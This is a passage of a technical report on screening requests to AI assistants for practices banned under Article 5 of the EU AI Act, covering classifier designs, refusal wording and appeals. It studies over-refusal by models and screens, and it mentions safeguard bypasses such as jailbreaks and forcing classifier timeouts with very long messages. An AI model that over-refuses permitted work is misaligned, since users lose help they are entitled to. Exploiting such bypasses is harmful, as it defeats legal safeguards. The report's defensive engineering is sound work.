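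The company should therefore start with the narrow rule for a general-purpose assistant. It can widen the rule where the classifier cannot check a condition, such as consent to intimate images. It could also block requests to infer the emotions of named employees from text, since the law is unsettled, while still allowing requests that only discuss the subject. The company should record each extension as its own choice, so that nobody later mistakes it for a legal requirement.

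### Adapting the rules to the deployer

The right decision on the same request can differ between products. If possible, the company should determine the setting from the customer's contract or account, because users can claim to work anywhere.

In an HR tool, most of the people discussed are employees or applicants, so the classifier can assume that a person is one or the other unless the request shows otherwise. The European Commission notes that member states may adopt rules more favourable to workers than Article 5, and that these could forbid emotion recognition at work even for medical reasons. A company that sells its tool in several countries may therefore need national versions of its screening rule.

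A school's rule should cover both teachers and students, and should allow role-play that does not count towards an assessment. A classifier cannot tell from a drama student's recording whether it will affect the student's marks, so the school should decide this beforehand.

A police supplier that blocked every mention of facial recognition or crime prediction would prevent much lawful work, such as searching recordings after a crime or analysing where burglaries happen. It could allow requests for such work and send requests for predictions about individuals to a reviewer, who would need to check whether the police already have objective facts that link the person to a crime.

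The company behind a public chatbot usually knows little about the user, who may be a parent, a manager or a novelist. Most decisions will depend on the request itself, so near misses are especially important.

Some problems require changing the product rather than screening requests. The Future of Privacy Forum considers it unclear whether the emotion recognition ban covers a system that mainly transcribes meetings but can also infer emotions. If the software automatically labels every speaker's mood, there is no user request to block, so the provider would have to switch the feature off.

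### Who approves and revises the rules

Writing screening rules requires legal expertise and knowledge of how people phrase their requests, and few employees have both. Neumann and colleagues describe how, on centrally moderated platforms, policy specialists draft the guidelines, and moderators and domain experts help test and adjust them. For Article 5, a lawyer could confirm the conditions and exceptions, and staff who handle user complaints could supply examples. One named manager should approve the final text and answer for it. An engineer should not be able to change what the screen blocks just by editing a prompt.

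Neumann and colleagues would limit automation further, arguing that language models should only assist human decisions because they cannot take responsibility for their own. Although a company cannot have a person decide on every chat message, it can have people write the screening rules and reconsider disputed refusals.

Each rule should have an identifier, a version number and a reference to its legal source. *Policy-as-Prompt* (2025) warns that moderation systems are harder to audit when changes to prompts are difficult to track. The reference should cite the Article itself, because even official summaries contain errors. The Bundesnetzagentur's overview lists the same conditions for points (a) and (b), although point (b) does not require a manipulative technique. A company that copied this list would allow some exploitation of vulnerable people that the Act bans.

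The approving manager should reopen a rule when the law or its interpretation changes. The European Commission says it will review its guidelines regularly, and those on the two newest bans are still in draft. Repeated complaints about the same kind of refusal are another reason to revise a rule.

Even a small revision needs testing. *Case as Judge* (2026) notes that minor changes in a policy's wording can alter decisions about the same content. Replacing the model can also alter decisions. In the compliance-checker study, a chatbot was given the same scenario on two different models. With one, it classified the system as prohibited, and with the other, it correctly classified it as high-risk.

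Badhe and Tiwari show that a rule written only to fix past mistakes can make a classifier worse, because it may also catch requests that the classifier used to handle correctly. The change in accuracy is the number of errors fixed minus the number of new errors, divided by the number of test cases. For example, a company might add a rule against questions about "how the team feels" and test it on 1,000 stored requests. If the rule fixes 12 errors but causes 30 new ones, accuracy falls by 1.8 percentage points.

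Badhe and Tiwari had the model cite a rule's identifier with each decision so they could see which rule was responsible. They then kept the reliable rules, repaired those that caused new errors and removed those the model never used. A company could do the same with its stored near misses, rerunning all of them before it approves a change.

*Case as Judge* would give stored cases a larger role. Its system decides on each new item by a vote among the stored cases similar enough to it, and staff change the policy by relabelling cases. This avoids the problem of sensitive wording, but it may suit Article 5 less well. The requests about a sleepy driver and a happy driver are almost identical, and a system that relies on similarity could easily give them the same label.

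## Building the classifier and placing it before the model

The classifier in a request screen can be anything from a keyword list to a large language model. A keyword list takes less than a millisecond but cannot apply a rule like the five questions on workplace emotions. A language model can, but it may take several seconds and costs far more to run. OpenAI and Anthropic reduce the delay and cost by running a cheap check on every request and a more careful one only on those that look suspicious.

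### Keyword rules

LiteLLM is open-source software that companies use as a gateway between their applications and models from many suppliers. It includes keyword filters that run on the gateway itself. According to the release notes for *v1.81.14*, these filters add less than 0.1 milliseconds and cost nothing per request. The notes also report that the financial advice filter made no errors on 207 test messages and the insult filter made none on 299. Test sets this small include only a fraction of the ways real users phrase things.

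The software also has templates for Article 5 in English and French. *Add French language support for EU AI Act Article 5 guardrail* (ishaan-jaff, 2026) describes how the French one works. The filter first checks a list of exceptions, and passes any request that contains "recherche sur" (research on), whatever else it says. It then blocks requests that contain certain phrases, such as "système de crédit social" (social credit system). It also blocks requests that combine a word for an action, such as "noter" (to rate), with a banned subject, such as "comportement social" (social behaviour).

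An automated code reviewer found several faults in the first version. The filter never loaded the word combinations, which made up about half of the template, and the English template had the same problem. The tests had passed because they used only phrases that always trigger a block. The exception "jeu" (game) also matched part of "enjeu" (an issue at stake), so any request containing that word skipped every check. ishaan-jaff fixed both faults before adding the template to LiteLLM in February 2026. The reviewer also warned that the filter would block "analyser l'inconscient du patient" (analyse the patient's unconscious), an ordinary phrase in psychology, but the words that trigger this block stayed in the template.

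Keyword lists are easy to edit, but they miss requests phrased in ordinary language, so they are more useful for catching blatant requests and as a backup when a better classifier is unavailable.

### Similarity to stored examples

An embedding model converts a text into a list of numbers, called a vector, so that texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. A screen can store the vectors of known prohibited requests and compare each new request with them. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in exactly the same direction:

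similarity(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The screen flags a request if its similarity to the closest stored example is above a threshold. Staff can extend the rule by adding an example, without retraining. The method also catches many rewordings that a keyword list would miss. LiteLLM offers its topic blocker in both a keyword and an embedding version.

Near misses such as the question about the sleepy driver remain a problem, so similarity works better for finding requests that need a closer look than for deciding which to block.

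### Small trained classifiers

A company can also train a small model on labelled requests to score each new request in a fraction of a second. Training can teach it distinctions that are hard to express in keywords. But when the rule changes, the company usually has to relabel its examples and retrain the model.

Few companies have a large collection of real Article 5 requests, so most of the training examples would have to be synthetic. One way to produce them is to instruct a language model, as *Poly-Guard* (2025) did, to write realistic requests that would break a particular rule of the AI Act without making the violation too obvious. *Safety Compliance* (2025) likewise generated benchmark cases from the Act's chapters, including the one on prohibited practices.

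A classifier also needs examples of what to allow. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes an open classifier for incoming requests, developed from a written "constitution" that lists both the harmful behaviour to block and the legitimate contexts to preserve, including journalism, compliance review and victim support. A broad Article 5 rule would wrongly block such uses.

Anthropic used a similar method for its first *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which guard its Claude models against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The classifiers increased the cost of running the model by 23.7% and the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that they cut the success rate of jailbreaks, which are attempts to get round a model's safeguards, from 86% to 4.4%.

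### Language models given the written rules

A company can give a language model its screening rules along with each request instead of training a classifier on examples. It can then change a rule immediately by editing the text. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* presents an open model built for this, which reasons about a written policy before giving a verdict. OpenAI acknowledges that this takes more computing power and time, but considers the flexibility sometimes worth it. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains how to write such a policy, including how long to make it.

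The model comes in two sizes, about 20 billion and 120 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). TechInformed reports that the smaller one fits on a graphics card with 16 GB of memory. In OpenAI's own tests, both applied several policies at once more accurately than the much larger GPT-5 did, although classifiers trained on many labelled examples could still do better on some complex risks. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* finds that the safety training did not lower the underlying model's performance on a general knowledge test in 14 languages, which is only indirect evidence about moderation.

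Small guard models, which are language models trained to classify requests and answers as safe or unsafe, can perform nearly as well as larger ones. *AdaGuard* (2026) compared several using F1, a score out of 100 that falls when a classifier misses violations or flags harmless text. Across all tasks, AdaGuard, with 4 billion parameters, scored 90.3, and gpt-oss-safeguard, with 20 billion, scored 90.5. On policies supplied at the time of the request, AdaGuard scored 88.2, the highest of any dedicated guard model, but Gemma 4, a general model with 26 billion parameters and no guard training, scored 88.8. A company that already runs a capable general model may therefore not need a dedicated guard model.

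Delay depends largely on whether the model writes out its reasoning. In the measurements for *LPG* (2026), guard models that did so were more than ten times slower. Researchers have tried several ways to avoid this:

- *RealGuard* (2026) replaces most of the written reasoning with internal calculations. It used 82 to 167 times fewer reasoning tokens (the word fragments that models process) and scored higher on requests than GuardReasoner, a model that reasons in words.
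- *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) gives a quick verdict first and an explanation only on demand.
- *Jev-Guard* (2026) first selects the relevant policy from an editable tree, which includes legal compliance, and then classifies the request under it. The two steps together took 240 milliseconds on average, and its safety verdicts were correct in 93.7% of 7,033 cases.

None of these scores measures performance on Article 5, where the general models that Hu and colleagues compared did poorly.

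### Which open classifiers accept an Article 5 rule

Many companies would start with a downloadable guard model. Some accept new rules, while others can apply only the categories they were trained on. *OwlSight* (2026) compared several guard models, giving custom criteria to gpt-oss-safeguard, ShieldGemma and Llama Guard 4, but using Qwen3Guard's built-in categories because they are fixed.

| Classifier | Parameters | Input | Custom Article 5 rule? |
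|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard (OpenAI) | 20 or 120 billion | Text | Yes, as a written policy |
| ShieldGemma 1 (Google) | 2, 9 or 27 billion | Text | Yes, as a guideline that it answers with yes or no |
| ShieldGemma 2 (Google) | 4 billion | Images | Yes, but the result depends heavily on the wording |
| Llama Guard 4 (Meta) | 12 billion | Text and images | Yes, as an added category |
| Shieldstral | 3 billion | Text and images | Yes, as a yes-or-no question |
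| Qwen3Guard (Alibaba) | 8 billion in the *OwlSight* test | Text | No |

Llama Guard 4, from April 2025, appears to be the newest version of that model. NVIDIA's model card, *Llama Guard 4 12B* (2025), lists fourteen built-in hazards. One of them, child sexual exploitation, overlaps with point (bb). None corresponds to social scoring or emotion recognition, so the model does not screen for those practices with its standard settings.

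Google's *ShieldGemma* is a family of separate models for text and images, so a screen for an image editor would need both. In the ShieldGemma 2 model card, Google warns that the model is highly sensitive to how the user describes the safety principle and may struggle with ambiguous language. This matters for Article 5 because its rules depend on fine distinctions. In *Shieldstral*, Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues (2026) report that their 3-billion-parameter model can match or beat much larger models with fixed categories.

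Qwen3Guard has a switch between strict and loose moderation. *OpenGuardrails* (2025) criticises this as too coarse and instead lets the operator choose the active categories and a sensitivity between 0 and 1 for each request. A company could use this to apply stricter settings for a school than for a public chatbot, though choosing categories does not help if none of them covers the practices prohibited by Article 5.

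### Probes inside the main model

As a language model processes text, it calculates large sets of intermediate numbers, called activations. A probe is a small classifier trained on them. The simplest kind multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability. Because the main model has already calculated the activations, the probe adds almost no computation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) estimates about 377,000 operations per token for a probe on a mid-sized model, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

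Probes are less reliable on text unlike their training data. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) found that probes for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks failed on long texts when trained on short ones. Training them on long texts worked, but cost more than ten times as much for similar results. Probes are also hard to change. Those in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) apply one fixed policy to one model, and the paper leaves probes that can follow a written rule to future research.

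Many companies cannot use probes, because suppliers that offer a model through an API do not normally expose its activations. The main model also has to process a request before a probe can assess it, so a probe can only block the answer and is not a request screen in the strict sense.

### A two-stage screen

Anthropic's successor to its first classifiers uses a probe to check every exchange and send suspicious ones to a language-model classifier, which considers the user's request and the model's answer together. Cunningham and colleagues ran the system in the background for one month on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic to the second classifier, and the full system would have refused 0.05%. Anthropic estimates that the system adds about 1% to the computation. Testers found one serious weakness in more than 1,700 hours of trying to break the system.

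Anthropic describes the refusal rate as 87% lower than the first generation's 0.38%. The paper's comparison is less dramatic, since a later version of the older design refused 0.073% of traffic and a two-stage system without probes refused 0.036%. The probe mainly reduced compute, to about an eighth of what the two-stage system used without it.

These figures come from screening for weapons, which few users ask about. Questions about how colleagues feel are much more common, so an Article 5 screen would probably send more requests to its second stage. The design seems to work on other subjects. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) found that combining a probe with a language model worked better than using either alone on the same computing budget, though the combination did not beat running the strongest language model on every input.

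A company without access to the model's activations can use a small text classifier as the first stage. Cunningham and colleagues note that OpenAI's first stage for biological risks only checks whether the content relates to biology. An Article 5 version could check whether the user wants to assess, identify or depict real people, or to build something that does. It would rarely need retraining, because the second stage's written rules would contain the details of each prohibition.

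```
request = last message + earlier conversation + text from files
facts   = account type, system prompt, media the main model will receive

topic_score = fast_check(request)
if topic_score < 0.05 and there is no image, audio or video:
    send to main model and stop

label, rule, score = careful_check(request, images, facts, screening_rules)

if label is "block" and score >= 0.80:
    return the templated refusal for that rule
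else if label is "block" or "review":
    ask for the missing fact, or apply the product's default
else:
    send to main model
```

Suppose a manager uploads a video call and writes, "Look at the faces in our team call. Who resents the new rota?" The software collects the message, the earlier conversation and the relevant facts, including that the main model would receive the video. The upload alone sends the request to the second stage, because a check of the text cannot reveal what a video shows. The second classifier applies the rule on workplace emotions and returns "block" with a score of, say, 0.93. The software then sends the manager the refusal written for that rule, without passing anything to the main model.

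The fact that decides whether a request is prohibited may be elsewhere in the conversation, but small classifiers have difficulty with long inputs. Meta's *Prompt Guard*, which detects attempts to override a model's instructions, takes only 512 tokens at a time, and Meta recommends splitting longer prompts and checking the parts in parallel. For Article 5, splitting could separate a question about the speakers' mood from the sentence that identifies them as employees. Adding the latest question to every part would reduce this problem.

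**Attached files** can cause wrong refusals. For example, a user may only want a summary of a compliance report that describes social scoring in detail. The software should label the user's request and the attached text separately. None of the open classifiers in the table accepts audio, so for call recordings the screen has to rely on the user's question, any transcript and the fact that the main model will receive audio.

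The operator's system prompt, which tells the assistant how to behave, may show that the product is for HR departments. The classifier should use this as information about the setting, but it should not follow instructions in the system prompt or the user's message about how to label the request.

The two thresholds in the pseudocode are only examples. Cunningham and colleagues set the first one low enough to flag the vast majority of known attacks, because a false alarm at that stage only leads to a second check. A request that the first stage misses never reaches the second. If the first stage catches 95% of prohibited requests and the second catches 90% of those, the whole screen catches 85.5%.

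A lower first threshold also makes more users wait. If the fast check takes 5 milliseconds, the careful one takes a second, and 5.5% of requests go through both, the average delay is 60 milliseconds, but about one request in eighteen takes a second longer than the rest.

Anthropic's system uses a weighted average of the two classifiers' scores, with 55% of the weight on the probe, because the two tend to make different mistakes. Averaging is less suitable when the first stage only detects a topic, because a compliance officer's question would get a high topic score, which could push the average over the threshold for blocking.

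The company should also record which stage and rule led to each refusal, so that it can trace the cause of mistaken ones. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) found that an Anthropic model refused ordinary exam questions on anatomy and physiology, although Anthropic describes its biology and chemistry classifier as aimed at content that could help malicious actors. As outsiders, the testers could not tell whether that classifier was the cause.

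### Before the main model or in parallel

If the classifier runs before the main model, its delay adds to the user's wait. Suppose the classifier needs 240 milliseconds and the main model takes 600 milliseconds to start its answer. The user waits 840 milliseconds if the two run in sequence, but only 600 if they start together and the software holds back the answer until the classifier has finished. To reduce the wait, OpenAI sometimes runs its internal reasoning classifier alongside the conversation, and can still intervene if the classifier finds something unsafe.

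Running the screen first saves money on blocked requests. Cloudflare's *Keep AI interactions secure and risk-free with Guardrails in AI Gateway* describes a service that checks each prompt with Llama Guard and can block it before the main model processes it. The customer can also flag the prompt and let it through, which is useful for testing a new rule. LiteLLM has settings for checks before, during and after the model runs, and one that only keeps a log.

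There is also a legal reason to run the screen first. If the main model runs in parallel, it may already have made an inference banned under point (f) by the time the classifier blocks the answer, and it is uncertain whether withholding the answer would prevent a breach. Similarly, an image generator might already have created an illegal picture, and an agent might already have sent an email or started collecting images of faces.

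A parallel check is therefore best limited to text conversations where the model has no tools. For image editing and agents, the company should run the classifier first and accept the delay, or at least hold back every action until the classifier has finished.

### When the classifier fails

A classifier will eventually crash, take too long or return something that the software cannot interpret. A screen that "fails open" then lets the request through, while one that "fails closed" blocks it. Gateways let the operator choose between the two. The documentation for one outside service that LiteLLM supports includes a "block_on_error" setting, and LiteLLM's v1.81.14 release added a configurable fallback for when the gateway cannot reach a guardrail service.

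Blocking every request while the classifier is unavailable (failing closed) can cause more refusals than the classifier itself. If the classifier is unavailable for 0.1% of requests, failing closed produces twice the 0.05% refusal rate that Cunningham and colleagues measured. For a text assistant, where most prohibited requests are rare and the screen is largely a precaution, letting requests through (failing open) is usually reasonable during a short outage. The gateway can still apply its keyword rules.

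An assistant that edits photographs of people should fail closed, because its provider needs safeguards that reliably prevent the material covered by points (ba) and (bb). If the classifier fails, the provider could switch off only the image tool and leave the rest of the assistant running.

A failure on a single request also differs from a general outage because users can cause it deliberately. If very long messages make the classifier time out and the screen then lets them through, users will eventually discover that they can avoid the check by pasting in enough text. The software should send such a request to a slower check or ask the user to shorten it.

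Some failures produce no error message. Before its developer fixed it, the LiteLLM template ran normally but applied only half its rules. A company can detect such failures by sending the live screen a few requests it must block and a few it must let through, after every update and at regular intervals.

### Published screens for Article 5

There is little public evidence that companies screen user requests for practices prohibited by Article 5. The evidence consists mainly of products that vendors offer for this purpose, with little information about who uses the products or how often they are wrong.

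The LiteLLM templates are the best-documented example because anyone can read the code. The French one covers social scoring, emotion detection among employees, biometric categorisation and predictive policing, and also includes terms for subliminal manipulation. A blocked request returns error code 403 ("forbidden"), which the application has to turn into a message for the user. But the fact that a template exists does not show that companies have switched it on. Red Hat's *Guardrails* describes a service that uses the same LiteLLM filter on every request. The service's default settings block credit card numbers, passwords for online services and content such as hate speech and terrorism, none of which is an Article 5 category.

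Two vendors sell classifiers made for Article 5. *Foundation Guardrails for the EU AI Act* (Ahlawat, 2025) announces a set from Dynamo AI, based on small models trained on synthetic data. The set checks both requests and answers for social scoring, crime prediction and biometric categorisation, but only answers for manipulation and emotion recognition. Checking only answers makes sense for manipulation, which a request seldom reveals. For emotion recognition, it means the main model analyses the manager's video before the check takes place.

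F5's *EU AI Act Compliance Just Got Easier* (2025) describes a package of four classifiers, for manipulation, surveillance, social scoring and biometric data harvesting. The package also concentrates on the text the model generates. F5 tested it on 2,698 examples and calls it highly accurate, but gives no error rates. Dynamo AI gives none in its announcement either. Both products appeared in 2025, before points (ba) and (bb) existed, so a buyer would need to ask whether the vendor has added them.

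Velatir's *EU AI Act policy* lists subliminal techniques, social scoring and live biometric identification among the prohibited practices that the company's software detects. Two of these are among the hardest prohibited practices to recognise from a request.

The companies behind the largest assistants say less. OpenAI's *Complying with the EU AI Act's Prohibited Practices Requirements* tells customers that the company has "certain technical safeguards in place" and expects them to follow the law. It does not say whether these include a classifier for Article 5. Microsoft's restriction on Copilot in Teams shows that at least one large provider refuses some requests of this kind, though it does so as company policy.

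OpenAI has been more open about teen safety. In *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026), it released its complete policies, written as prompts for gpt-oss-safeguard. A provider could publish its Article 5 rules in the same form, which would let lawyers and researchers test them on their own requests.

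## What the user is told when a request is blocked

The main model never receives a blocked request, so it can't write the reply, and the user usually gets a templated refusal. Sometimes one company blocks the request and another writes the reply. When a classifier stops one of Anthropic's Claude models, the API returns a code, and Anthropic's *Streaming refusals* tells developers to write their own message to the user. Another version of the page says Anthropic also supplies a category and a one-line reason, such as "This request was declined because it could enable cyber harm."

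### Why companies use fixed text

With fixed text, everyone blocked under the same rule gets the same reply, and a lawyer can check it before any user sees it. It needs no model call, so it appears at once and costs almost nothing. It also cannot reveal the answer to a blocked request. A model that writes its own refusal might say that it cannot comment on why Marta looks so resentful, which would give the manager the answer.

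Fixed text also gives the company control over the tone. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang et al., 2026) classified the refusals of 16 models that were each sent 200 harmful prompts. About 70% of refusals gave an ethical reason, which puts the blame on the user, 23% gave no reason, and 6% cited the model's own rules. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models from early 2024 apologised in more than 90% of refusals, but those from early 2026 did so in 4% or fewer. The study did not test how users react. Still, a moral judgement is a poor fit for an Article 5 block, because the classifier often cannot tell whether the user has done anything wrong.

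The main drawback of fixed text is that it doesn't vary with context. A manager who wants to rank staff and a union official who is checking whether the software would do it get the same reply, so a template that implies bad intent implies it of the official too. If the template misstates the law, it misinforms every user who receives it until someone corrects it. *Breakdowns in Conversational AI* (2026) found that when a chatbot repeats a refusal word for word, users escalate or give up. After a second block in the same conversation, the software could show a different text that begins with how to reach a person.

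### How people react to refusals

In *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025), 480 people in the United States each judged eight prewritten answers while imagining a harmless or malicious reason for asking. The answers came in five styles: a flat refusal, a refusal with an explanation, a refusal that offered something related, a vague partial answer, and a full answer. People liked full answers best, even when they imagined a malicious reason. Among the other styles, the partial answer had the smallest negative effect, less than half that of a flat refusal. Refusals with an explanation or an offer of something related fell in between.

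The partial answers in this experiment included no notice that anything had been withheld. That may be why people liked them, but it makes the style unsuitable for a request screen. Users who do not know about a refusal cannot contest it, and they may mistake an incomplete answer for a complete one.

Explanations help less when refusals are common. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 599 people in the United States answers to 18 questions. Depending on the group, the AI refused to answer none, two or four of the questions, with or without giving a reason. When it refused two, giving a reason raised satisfaction with the refusals from 1.23 to 1.91 on a five-point scale. When it refused four, the rise from 1.24 to 1.41 was not statistically significant. The AI's reasons were missing or conflicting information rather than a rule, so the result may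 not fully apply to blocked requests. Participants were also more satisfied with wrong answers than with refusals, although they rated the wrong answers as less accurate than correct ones. High satisfaction is therefore weak evidence that a company has handled a request well.

Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, studied what users do after a refusal instead of what they report. A model may refuse a prompt once and answer a nearly identical one another time. Kireyev compared such cases in the logs of 15 models and checked whether the user sent another message. Of 13 estimates precise enough to use, seven showed that a refusal made another message less likely, by 3 to 17 percentage points. The other six showed no clear effect. On one version of GPT-4, short refusals reduced the likelihood by 16.6 points and long ones by 9.6, which fits the finding that people dislike bare refusals. However, the models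 are old, and many of the users were enthusiasts or testers.

### Two wordings for the same block

Suppose the screen blocks the manager who uploaded a team call and asked who resents the new rota. The company could cite the law:

> EU law prohibits this request. Article 5 of the AI Act bans emotion recognition in the workplace.

Or it could describe its own service:

> This service does not assess the emotions of employees or students from recordings.

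The legal wording is correct only if every condition of the ban is met, and the classifier seldom has enough information to determine that. If 300 of 1,000 people blocked under this rule had asked about customers or actors, the company would have told all 300 something false about their request. The wording is inaccurate even for the manager, because Article 5 bans supplying and using certain systems, not asking for something. The wording also leaves out the exception for medical and safety reasons, so an occupational doctor might conclude that no such use is ever lawful.

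The service wording describes the company's own rule, so it remains true even when the classifier misjudges a request. It is also the only honest wording when the company blocks more than the Act requires, as Microsoft does with questions about colleagues in Teams meetings.

But the service wording gives the manager too little information. A manager who thinks the refusal is only a limit of this product may upload the same video to another, and the employer could then break the law. The company can prevent this misunderstanding by adding a general sentence that is true whoever appears in the recording, such as "EU law bans many uses of AI to infer emotions at work."

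A firmer message suits requests for child sexual abuse material, since an ordinary user has no lawful reason to generate it. The company should still state the rule without accusing the user, because the classifier may have misread the request. Some models that Li and colleagues tested responded to violent requests by suggesting that the user see a mental health professional. The researchers warn that such concern can come across as a judgement on the user.

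### What a good template contains

A template for the rule on workplace emotions might read:

> We did not answer this request because it appeared to ask for an assessment of employees' or students' emotions from a recording. This service does not offer such assessments, and EU law bans many of them. You can ask for a summary of what people said, or ask how the law works. If you think we misunderstood your request, you can ask a person to review it. Reference: EM-2.

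The message begins with **what the company declined**, in enough detail for users to see whether the screen classified their request correctly. "We can't help with that" would not give the union official enough detail to tell.

**The reason** given to the user should be stated with no more confidence than the classifier's result supports. "Appeared" shows that the request may have been misclassified, and "many such uses" allows for the exceptions in the law.

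Any alternative request suggested in a refusal message must itself pass the screen. If a user follows the advice to ask for a summary and is blocked again, the refusal has made things worse. The company should therefore run every suggestion through the screen before publishing the refusal template and after each change to the screening rules.

The template does not mention that the screen would have passed a question about customers. Including that would help honest users, but it would also show dishonest users which false claim to make. Honest users can instead ask for a review and tell a person that their question is about customers.

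### How a user can contest a block

Article 5 gives users no right to appeal when a company refuses a request, so unless another law applies, the company can decide what appeal process to offer. Microsoft has a guide for its own staff that lists the kinds of prompts Copilot rejects, suggests workarounds and explains where to report problems. A provider could offer customers a similar guide, though it would need to be careful about suggesting workarounds for rules that reflect a legal ban.

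A link in the refusal could open a short form that already contains the reference number. The user would agree to share the request and add any context that was not available to the screen. A reviewer would then check the request against the screening rule, rather than a general sense of what seems acceptable, and either allow it or explain why it remains blocked. The company would have to keep the request until the review is finished, which raises data protection questions.

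In a workplace product, the employer's administrator can often confirm facts, such as that a recording contains only customer calls, faster than the provider can. But the administrator should not be able to lift the block alone, because the employer would be the one breaking the ban.

### Alternatives to a refusal

Refusing is not always the best response to a doubtful request.

| Alternative | When it fits | Example | Main weakness |
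|---|---|---|---|
| Clarifying question | One missing fact decides the case | Asking who the speakers in a recording are | The user can lie |
| Partial answer | The lawful part is separate from the banned part | Summarising what staff said about the rota without judging their feelings | The model may include the banned part |
| Added instruction | The request is probably lawful, but the answer could go too far | Telling the model to explain the law without assessing anyone in the attached video | The model may ignore the instruction |
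| Human review | An exception depends on evidence | An employer wants to measure stress in crane operators for safety | It is slow |

A clarifying question should be neutral. "Who are the speakers?" reveals less about which answer will get the request through than "Are these customers?" The software can ask the question in fixed text, so asking takes no more work than refusing.

Leaving the question to the main model is less reliable. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) gave 13 models the same requests under different system prompts. Telling the models to clarify unclear requests raised the share of replies that asked for clarification from 32% to 47%. Many of the requests needed no clarification, but the rise still shows that an instruction makes clarification more likely but does not guarantee it.

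The same study measured whether instructions make models better judges or only more cautious. It used two quantities from signal detection theory:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

H is the share of unsafe requests that a model refuses, F is the share of safe requests that it refuses, and z converts a share into a position on the normal curve. A higher d′ means the model separates the two groups better, and a lower c means it refuses more requests of both kinds. c fell from 0.51 with vague instructions to 0.44 with explicit ones and 0.36 with explicit ones that included a default for doubtful cases, while d′ hardly changed (2.36, 2.35 and 2.41). A company that attaches "be careful with Article 5" to doubtful requests should therefore expect more refusals of both kinds. An instruction to do one specific thing, such as summarising only the words, is more promising, though the study did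 not test any such instruction for Article 5.

### Safe completions

OpenAI has trained its models to give partial answers systematically. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe a method that judges the safety of the model's answer instead of the user's intent. The model first learns to choose between a direct answer, a safe completion (general guidance without dangerous detail) and a refusal that gives a brief reason and suggests alternatives. Further training then rewards each answer according to a simple formula:

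reward = helpfulness × safety

Both factors range from 0 to 1. A detailed but clearly dangerous answer might score 1 × 0 = 0, a bare refusal 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, and a refusal with useful alternatives 0.6 × 1 = 0.6. The model therefore learns to help as far as it safely can.

OpenAI compared GPT-5, trained this way, with o3, an older model trained to refuse, on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT. GPT-5 gave safe answers more often, by 9 percentage points on prompts with unclear intent and 10 points on malicious ones. Human reviewers compared the two on 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. They rated 90% of GPT-5's answers safe, against 85% for o3, and found GPT-5 more helpful in 56% of comparisons and o3 in 32%. The two models differ in more than their safety training, so OpenAI also trained two models that differed only in that respect. Their safety was similar (90% against 87%),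 and reviewers preferred the safe-completion model for helpfulness by 53% to 30%.

Research has found weaknesses in partial answers. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026) reports that models can seem safe on average yet treat matched versions of the same task inconsistently, and that a slight rewording can change the result. *RefusalBench* (2026), which tested 18 leading models on biology, notes that partial help ranged from a full protocol with a disclaimer to harmless related information. *ALTSTEER* (2026) takes the more cautious approach of keeping the refusal but steering the model towards explaining it and offering constructive alternatives.

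Safe completions work best when the danger comes from specific details, which isn't the case for most Article 5 bans. Telling the manager that "a couple of people seem unhappy" is less precise than naming them, but the system has still inferred employees' emotions. A blurry intimate image of a real person may still be an intimate image. Partial answers are more useful when someone asks for help building a tool. For example, an assistant could explain how facial recognition databases work without writing the scraper.

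### The refusal in the user's language

A company can have fixed text translated and checked in advance. Machine translation when a request is refused would lose much of the benefit of legal review, because a small change can turn "appeared to ask" into "asked". Translators should take legal terms from the official version of the AI Act in each language. The translations take work to maintain, since eight templates in 24 languages make 192 texts, and changing one template means updating 24 of them.

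The software also has to choose the language of the notice. The user's latest message is usually the best guide, but a short one such as "Video OK?" may not be enough to identify the language. The software can then reasonably use the language of the interface.

The findings on refusal styles may not hold across the EU. Zheng et al. and Nahar et al. recruited only people in the United States, and Kireyev used only conversations that began in English. A direct refusal that seems clear in one language may seem rude in another, so native speakers should test the templates.

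### What happens to the rest of the conversation

If a blocked message stays in the conversation, it can cause further refusals. The manager might give up on the rota question and ask for a list of action points, but a classifier that reads the whole conversation would process the earlier request again. Anthropic warns developers about these further refusals and advises them to remove or rephrase the blocked message, or to clear the history.

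But the classifier still needs the blocked message, in case the manager uploads the recording again and calls the same people customers. The company can therefore keep separate histories for the classifier and the main model. The classifier's history includes the blocked message, marked as blocked, and the classifier uses it only for facts about the people and the setting. The main model's history leaves out the message and its attachments. If the video stayed there, the main model might still answer a vague follow-up such as "And the second person?"

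The main model should receive a short note that the screen blocked a request and under which rule. Otherwise, the model may invent a reason when the user asks why.

Some users send a blocked request again. In one group of GPT-3.5 conversations that Kireyev examined, 78% of the non-empty messages after a refusal repeated or escalated the request. Many users also sent an empty message, which made the model try again and often produced the content it had just refused. A classifier based on a language model can also change its decision when it receives the same request again, so the software should reuse the first decision for an identical request until the user adds a new fact or a reviewer lifts the block.

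Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* also mentions switching to another model when the first one stops. That may help if the first model was too cautious, but not if the request was blocked under Article 5, because the second model would still be inferring the emotions of the manager's staff.

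## Measuring wrong refusals and missed requests

The company learns about some of its wrong refusals when users contest them. Users don't complain about a missed request, because they got what they asked for. The company therefore has to search for missed requests, which may be very few among a huge number of harmless ones.

### Recall, false positive rate and precision

Three measures describe how well a screen works. "Harmless" here means only that a request does not ask for a prohibited practice.

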